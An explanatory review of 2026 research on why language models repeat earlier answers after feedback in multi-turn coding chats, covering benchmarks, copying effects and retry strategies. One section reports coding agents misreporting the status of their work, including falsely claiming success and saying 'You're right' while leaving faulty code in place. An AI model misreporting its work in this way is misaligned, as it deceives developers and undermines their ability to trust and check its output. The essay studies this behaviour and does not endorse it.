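Programmers call signs of poor code "code smells". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, looked for similar signs in conversations. They sampled 378 coding chats from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Four experienced researchers developed categories from 80 of the chats, and four graduate students labeled the rest.

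| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Omitted a requirement from earlier in the chat | 38.35% |
| Broke something that had worked | 28.63% |
| Repeated the previous answer | 11.06% |
| Contradicted an earlier answer | 7.37% |
| Called earlier code in the wrong way | 6.67% |
| Four other problems | 1.10% to 4.39% each |

The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, and the nine add up to almost 105%, so some chats or answers must have more than one label. We therefore can't conclude that one coding chat in nine contains a repeated answer. An answer counted as repetitive if it had the same meaning as the previous one despite a new instruction or feedback, so the category includes both verbatim repetition and rewording.

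In the paper's example of verbatim repetition, a user asked for the length of one of their inputs, `NAME_1`. The model returned its entire previous answer, including the explanation and code examples. The question was new and needed only a short reply, so the model didn't repeat itself for lack of anything to add.

The most common problem is the omission of an earlier requirement, which can be harder to notice. One chat began with a plan for predicting house prices, which included collecting the data, cleaning it, training a model and evaluating the results. The user then asked for the Python code, which left out the cleaning step and so didn't handle missing values or outliers. The code was more detailed than the plan, but a user who was pleased to get working code might not have gone back to check what was missing.

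A model can also repeat an answer it gave before its most recent one. One user asked for a text diagram of a chessboard after a pawn had moved from e2 to e4. The first diagram still showed the pawn on e2. The second cleared e2 but left e4 empty, and when the user pointed this out, the third put the pawn back on e2. Comparing each answer only with the one before it would miss this kind of repetition.

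### Six models and a simulated user

Most of those chats involved models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested six newer ones, with GPT-4 simulating the user. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a checklist. Whenever an answer scored below 9, GPT-4 turned the grader's error report into a new request, for up to 11 turns. Gemini 3 Flash helped label the problems.

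| Model | Omitted a requirement | Broke something that worked | Repeated the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.86% | 34.78% | 48.83% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50.00% | 33.52% | 28.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.65% | 8.65% | 56.76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.38% | 55.17% | 39.50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.24% | 44.44% | 34.30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.13% | 37.16% | 32.57% |

The repetition rates in the paper's text don't match those in its table. In the text, GPT-4o has the lowest rate, 25.42%, but in the table its rate is 48.83%. The text also gives 39.50% as the highest rate, although Gemini's is 56.76%. A later table uses 48.83% again, so that is probably the intended figure. Depending on which figure is right, GPT-4o is either one of the most repetitive models in the test or the least repetitive.

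All of these rates are much higher than the 11.06% from real chats, partly because of how the test works. The percentages appear to be shares of all a model's answers, and a model that is stuck writes more answers. The paper gives 170 tasks per model, but its success rates are consistent with 60. If there were 60, Gemini solved 42 in an average of 4.1 turns and failed 18 after 11 turns each, so the failed tasks produced 198 of its 370 answers. A person would often have given up or fixed the code by hand long before the eleventh turn. The simulated user's requests may also have been unclear, and a controlled experiment is needed to establish whether models give exactly the same answer again when the feedback is perfect.

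Zhang and colleagues propose adding two steps before each answer, and they use GPT-4o for both. The first keeps a list of the requirements that still apply, with newer instructions replacing older ones. The second checks the latest request against that list, resolves conflicts and gives the answering model a checklist.

With these steps, the share of answers in which the models repeated themselves fell from 48.83% to 36.79% for GPT-4o, from 56.76% to 43.24% for Gemini and from 39.50% to 28.21% for Qwen2.5-32B. These reductions are useful, but the effect on finished work was small. Across all six models, the number of solved tasks rose from 303 to 312 out of 360. The largest gain for any one model was four tasks out of 60 (6.67 percentage points), and one model solved two fewer tasks than before.

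The test also lacks a comparison in which GPT-4o rewrites the request without keeping a list, so the list may not be what helped. Still, repeating the earlier facts in every message also improved GPT-4o's scores in Laban and Hayashi's experiments.

### Taking the earlier answers away

A model might repeat itself because its earlier answers influence the next one too much. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by shortening the conversation history. They had GPT-5.2 and three small open models write new answers to the users' messages in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. GPT-5 then compared the answers written with each shortened history to those written with the full history.

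| History the model received | Models that stayed on topic about as well | Models with about the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages, one-sentence summaries of answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and answer | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages, no answers | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a loose standard, because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Also, 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense without any history. These messages provide little evidence about follow-ups that ask for more detail, which depend on the earlier answer.

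One-sentence summaries worked best and shortened the models' answers by about 25%. In one conversation about RMSProp, a method for training neural networks, the user asked why it divides by a certain quantity, and then whether this would slow training when the network was far from the solution. With the full history, the model replied with eight points. Only two dealt with the new question, and the others mostly answered the previous one again. With summaries, the reply was about a third as long and addressed what the user had asked.

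One sentence is probably too short to summarize a technical design. A one-sentence summary of the webhook answer would likely omit the 10-second timeout, and the next version might then use a different one. A full list of the settled decisions would avoid this.

### Faults that earlier answers cause

Huang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for faults that earlier answers had caused. It flagged 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 answers (14.3%), with at least one in 59 of the 150 conversations.

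The most common fault was "intent override", in which the model continues with an earlier task or assumption instead of following the user's new instruction. It affected 39 answers, or about 5% of the total. The category includes errors other than repetition, such as a model confusing a new location in a story with an earlier one. Another 30 answers reused unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false fact.

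In some of the examples, the second answer clearly rewords the first. After Qwen3-4B explained how to call one Python function inside another, the user asked it to reflect on its response, and it wrote a second tutorial on the same subject. In another conversation, a user designing a storage system asked for a revised plan that prioritized redundancy, space efficiency and replacement cost. According to GPT-5, a small DeepSeek model "largely repeats earlier plans" without addressing those priorities. GPT-5 also criticized an answer from the DeepSeek model that "stays high-level and repeats a plan instead of executing concrete steps".

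That last remark describes one coarse answer followed by another, but it is about a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues didn't count how often this happened. The remarks they quote about GPT-5.2 are all favorable.

To check whether long histories in general were to blame, Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, using Wikipedia passages for most cases and random Python code for the code faults. GPT-5.2 then answered again, in one case apologizing for its "unrelated garbage text", and Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer flagged any of the 96 cases in the three main categories.

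This is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier looked for faults that came from earlier answers, and the random text that replaced those answers contained almost nothing relevant to carry over. An answer could still have been wrong without the classifier flagging it. Some faults might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

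They also tested math problems, where accuracy can be measured without a classifier. Laban and Hayashi had split these problems across several messages, and removing the model's earlier answers recovered part of the accuracy lost to the split. In one problem, Qwen3-4B had assumed that a tree was 10 inches thick, calculated its volume and based every later step on that number. Without its earlier answers, it used only the facts from the user and got the right result.

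### When the model claims to have fixed the answer

None of these studies counted how often a model claims to have expanded an answer it hasn't changed. The closest examples involve corrections to code. In one, a user told GPT-5.2 that its code for drawing a chart was wrong and supplied the right commands. The reply began "You're right" and used the new commands, but it kept import lines that, according to Huang and colleagues, refer to parts of the library that don't exist.

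In an older conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to correct a program that should have kept a population of 10 individuals. The first correction left 2, the second left 8 and the third left 2 again. The user then gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new conversation. The code was different each time, so a reader comparing the versions would have thought the model was making progress. The repeated result was visible only when the program ran.

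Logs from coding agents provide data on the broader problem of agents misreporting their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The category covers any wrong report of success, whether the agent did most of the work or none of it.

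The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which somebody had already objected, and the share of all sessions is lower. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which Transluce, a group that studies AI behavior, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. The two analyses define the problem differently, so the true rate of false progress reports could be well above 1.8%.

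Most reports from agents are probably accurate. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked what Claude told a developer during a project of about 21,000 lines of code. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% of the time when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one error. These figures come from a single project, but they suggest that a developer should check a proposed design more carefully than a statement that the tests passed.

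### Users and labels

Repetition late in a conversation isn't always a failure, because the model may have little left to add. *Useless but Safe? (2026)*, a benchmark in which users clarify what they want over several turns, measures how much of an answer restates earlier content. Without new information from the user, this share rose from 44.2% at turn 4 to 59.2% at turn 12. When the user did clarify, it rose from 36.2% to 77.4%, because the models had already covered most of the checklist.

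Newer logs cover newer models, but their users are still unrepresentative. The data from Baumann and colleagues include almost 18,000 recent sessions. Users in these sessions corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. They had all chosen to publish their sessions, so they were mostly early adopters. The categories also don't separate repeated answers from other disappointing ones.

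Labels that a model assigns add further uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the episodes it had extracted, it rejected 46% of them, often because the developer had never expressed dissatisfaction or the log didn't contain enough evidence. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The 14.3% from Huang and colleagues may be too high because it comes from a classifier without such a second pass, although the researchers reviewed some of the flagged answers themselves.

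Tang and colleagues could count a problem only if the developer mentioned it, so they missed developers who quietly rewrote the code or closed the chat. They also missed anyone who believed a false claim that the answer had been expanded, since those developers had no reason to complain.

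## Controlled experiments on repeated output after feedback

When a model repeats an answer in a chat log, we often can't tell whether the follow-up was too vague or the model failed to act on a clear one. Several experiments address this by giving models accurate feedback, sometimes a complete list of what is still wrong. Many models still repeat themselves, although the strongest rarely do on tasks that a program can check.

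### Eight chances to fix a text

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models short writing tasks with exact rules. There were 480 tasks of each of these kinds:

- **Length:** write an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and include certain words or phrases.
- **Wording:** use certain words, in some tasks at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
- **Sentences:** write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range.

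After each failed draft, a program reported every remaining fault. If a text had 112 words instead of 100, for example, the report gave both counts and the number of words to delete. The model then received its draft and the report and tried again, up to eight times. The table gives the share of tasks that some of the models completed.

| Model | Length | Wording | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
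| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol got only 5.2% of its first drafts right on the length tasks, but its success rate rose to 32.4% after one revision and 84.3% after three. One failed correction is therefore weak evidence that a strong model is stuck.

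Model size predicted success poorly, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than a Qwen model four times as large. Better first drafts don't explain Llama's advantage. When Llama and GLM-4 9B both revised GLM's drafts for 240 length tasks, Llama succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%.

Some models often fail to make a small change when asked. Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to lengthen or shorten the same texts by 1 to 50 words. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in 49.8% of the tests, compared with 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without post-training, the rates were 35.9% for Qwen and 46.2% for Llama, so post-training seems to have made Qwen more likely to leave the length unchanged and Llama much less likely. It also made Qwen less likely to move further from the target length (14.2% of tests, down from 47.3%), so some of the unchanged results may have replaced edits in the wrong direction or of the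 wrong size.

### Fixed points and cycles

Altogether, 12,170 runs failed, and most of them included a draft that exactly repeated an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues call the end of a run a fixed point if the last three drafts are identical. They call it a cycle if the run ends with the same block of two to four drafts twice in a row, such as A, B, A, B.

| How the failed runs ended | Length | Wording | Sentences |
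|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Cycle | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Some other repetition | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| No repetition | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| Number of failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

Counting all kinds of repetition together, 84.8% of failed runs on length tasks repeated an earlier text exactly, as did 78.7% on wording tasks and 90.2% on sentence tasks.

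These are shares of failed runs, and weaker models produced most of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about 3 of its 1,440 runs and Claude Opus 5 in about 15. The figures describe what usually happens when a model fails a task, not how often a current model repeats itself.

More attempts rarely helped once a run had failed eight times. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions in total. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B, while 19 exceeded the model's context window.

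Repetition was linked to failure even earlier. Among runs still unsolved after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 95% lower for a run made up entirely of repeats than for a similar run with none. The estimate adjusts for how far each draft was from meeting the rules. It doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because a model that can't do the task may both repeat itself and fail.

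### Why a failed text comes back

A failed answer in the conversation can make a model more likely to repeat that answer, even if an error message follows it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

In one set of tests, the models worked as office assistants and wrote short commands to use tools such as a calendar. A command might fail because it gave a date as "September 19, 2026" when the calendar required 2026-09-19. In another set, the models had to repair Python functions that contained a deliberate mistake.

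Let C be the conversation before the attempt, a the failed action and e the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

Here P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. An effective error message makes the failed action less likely, so G is positive. But average G was negative for all six models. In the office tests it was −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed command became about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03).

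To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, such as "Call recorded." The change then splits into two terms:

−G = copying + meaning

copying = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The copying term is the effect of having the failed text in the conversation. The meaning term is the additional effect of feedback that it failed. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term was 2.24, which gives a G of −13.91.

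Across the six models, the failed text accounted for 83% of the increase in the likelihood of repetition in the office tests. The error messages made repetition slightly more likely too, perhaps because they named the tool and its inputs again. In the programming tests, error messages could make repetition less likely, but the effect was far too small to matter. For one model, the error message lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.67, while copying raised it by 71.02.

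Gumaan also compared four possible actions: the failed command, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed command's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The correct command shared most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

Shorter or more informative error messages had no measurable effect on repetition. Quoting the failed command in the message made repetition a little more likely, and a second identical failure made it even more likely. This suggests that pasting a rejected passage back into the chat could encourage the model to reproduce it, though nobody has tested this with a large chat model.

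The main reason for caution is that copying was weaker in larger models from the same family. A line through the results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Huang and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.2, found that faults in earlier answers can carry over into new ones, but they didn't measure whether an error message makes a failed answer more or less likely.

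### Removing, replacing or forbidding the failed text

Gumaan then tested several remedies on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 24 office tasks with up to six actions each. The software always picked the most probable token.

| What happened after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model saw the failed command and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
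| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Model saw a description instead of the command | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Software deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Model saw the command and error, but software blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repetition. It restored the input that had produced the failure, so the model usually produced the same command again.

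The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, since the drop from 31% to 24% could be due to chance. In the earlier tests, it also left the probability of the failed command essentially unchanged. But the share of tasks the model solved was 17 percentage points higher with the instruction (95% confidence interval 4 to 33). Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

A description might say that an argument was badly formatted, without showing the command. With only 24 tasks, the drop in repetition from 31% to 16% could be due to chance. The probability measurements are better evidence because they cover all six models. In those measurements, the description removed 76% of the increase in probability caused by the failure record. In a further test on two of the models, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing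 the text and not from the explanation.

Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the software needed a command, and changing the record of earlier failures can't fix that. In one run with exact repeats blocked, the model kept its failed command and added pieces of the error message to it.

Jiang and colleagues tested a milder form of deletion on larger models. They took runs on length tasks in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself, and continued each run twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its fault report.

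Without the earlier history, the probability that the next draft differed from every previous one rose by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. More of the models' edits also went in the right direction, but most runs still failed. Final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama (from 9 of 83 runs to 18) and 5.0 points for GLM (from 4 of 120 to 10).

### Larger models with vague and specific feedback

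*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how 34 models revised their answers after a vague request to improve them and after specific feedback. Its 1,000 problems, which include law essays and mathematics, average about ten checklist items each. An answer passes only if it meets every item, and each model could revise its answer up to four times.

| Model | First answer | After revisions without feedback | After revisions with failed items named |
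|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed. When models received only half of the items, they addressed those but still did poorly on the rest. A user who names three of ten missing decisions therefore can't count on the model to find the other seven.

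These results probably overstate what a user can achieve by naming a gap. Lee and colleagues based most of the checklists on reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the missing content. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own omissions.

The study also suggests that, apart from copying, models may repeat an answer because they wrongly judge it to be complete. Without feedback, models could decide when to stop revising, and most stopped around the third or fourth turn with many items still unmet. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer. In one example, it concluded by the third turn that its solution was correct and needed no substantive changes.

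But specific feedback doesn't always work. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick on mathematics, science and factual questions. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answers and explained what was wrong with each attempt without revealing them. The models had up to ten rounds to correct themselves.

Accuracy usually rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then leveled off, below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models fell 15–25% short of that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that those were wrong, although trying the others would eventually have led to the right answer.

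Poor feedback explains only some of these failures. On four of the tests, another model labeled why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, never got certain questions right. It attributed 63–100% of these cases to a failure to use clear feedback, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

Making the output more random didn't help much. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

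In *Feedback Friction*, the model has to work out a single correct answer that the feedback withholds, while in RefineBench it often has to add something the feedback names. Asking for a missing retry schedule is closer to the RefineBench task, because the developer would accept any sensible schedule.

### Loops within one answer

Users also say a model is repeating itself when it gets stuck in a loop partway through an answer. This can happen without a follow-up message, and it has different remedies. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied these loops in Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, mostly by asking for long factual lists.

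In a tight loop, the model repeats the same short phrase until it reaches the output limit. In a soft loop, it continues the list but gives the same entry each time. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave mostly correct entries up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this task.

When the larger models had more room to write, they sometimes kept revising the same uncertain fact without settling it, a pattern called "doom looping". The wording changes each time, so a search for exact repeats can miss the loop.

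A common remedy is a repetition penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. It works poorly for technical answers because code has to reuse names and commands. At a setting of 1.30, one Gemma model began to invent commands in a programming task, and 22 of 30 attempts ran to the output limit with increasingly broken code. At 1.15, the code was unaffected.

Lazaridis and colleagues also reduced the loops by editing small parts of the models. On new prompts and random seeds, looping answers fell from 46 of 384 to 12. These edits can't supply a missing fact, and the study didn't test whether they prevent a model from repeating an entire earlier answer after feedback.

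When a model repeats a design, each answer is usually well formed and ends normally, and a reader can see the repetition only by comparing the answer with earlier ones.

### When a fresh start helps

Sources seem to conflict on whether starting again helps. Laban and Hayashi recommend taking a summary of the facts to a new conversation, and Yang (2026) goes further in *Why Retrying Fails*, arguing that clearing the history before a retry always helps. In Gumaan's test, however, a clean retry produced the most repetition.

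Yang's argument is mathematical. Suppose that the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and that each retry with the failed attempt still in view succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If clearing the history restores the original probability each time, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − p₀)^K

Yang applied this to published results for a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. These figures imply a p₁ of 11.3%. If the three attempts were independent, the agent would be expected to solve 98.6% of the tasks.

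This is weak evidence that the failed attempts did the harm. Yang chose p₁ to match the result, so the close fit adds little support. Retries also happen only on tasks the agent has already failed, which tend to be harder. Another agent in the same paper started fresh each time and still solved only 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts had been independent.

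The formula also assumes that a clean retry can produce a different answer, but at a temperature of zero an identical prompt tends to produce the same one.

In the history experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a model's first revision was the same as its first draft in 209 cases. Removing the history then left the task, that draft and its fault report, which was exactly the prompt the model had just answered. The model gave the same text again in 199 of them. These cases distorted some of the results. For Qwen3 14B on one kind of sentence task, removing the history seemed to reduce escape from repetition by 31.7 percentage points, but with these cases excluded, it increased escape by 13.0 points.

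The summary that Laban and Hayashi recommend avoids this problem because it combines facts the user gave one at a time, so the new prompt differs from every earlier one. Deleting everything loses those facts, and Huang and colleagues found that doing so made answers clearly worse.

A new conversation is therefore most likely to help when its first message includes the facts established since the original request and adds something that request lacked. Leaving out the wording of the rejected answer may also help. A more random setting might produce a different answer to the original request, but the request still wouldn't specify which decision was missing.

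None of these experiments asked a model to make a coarse design more specific, so applying their results to technical detail is an inference. A program can count words exactly, but a developer who asks for "more detail" may not know which decisions are still open. The evidence on copying also comes from very small models.

For the webhook service, a new conversation could begin like this:

> Write the retry rules for a service that delivers webhooks to customers. A team will build from your answer. Two decisions are settled: each attempt times out after 10 seconds, and any 2xx status code counts as success. A previous version said waits should get longer but gave no times. State which failures to retry, the wait before each retry in minutes, the total number of attempts, and what happens to the event after the last one.

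The message keeps both settled decisions, describes the fault in the old answer without quoting it, and names the decisions still open. If the reply is vague again, the developer could try another model. In *Feedback Friction*, different models got stuck on different questions.
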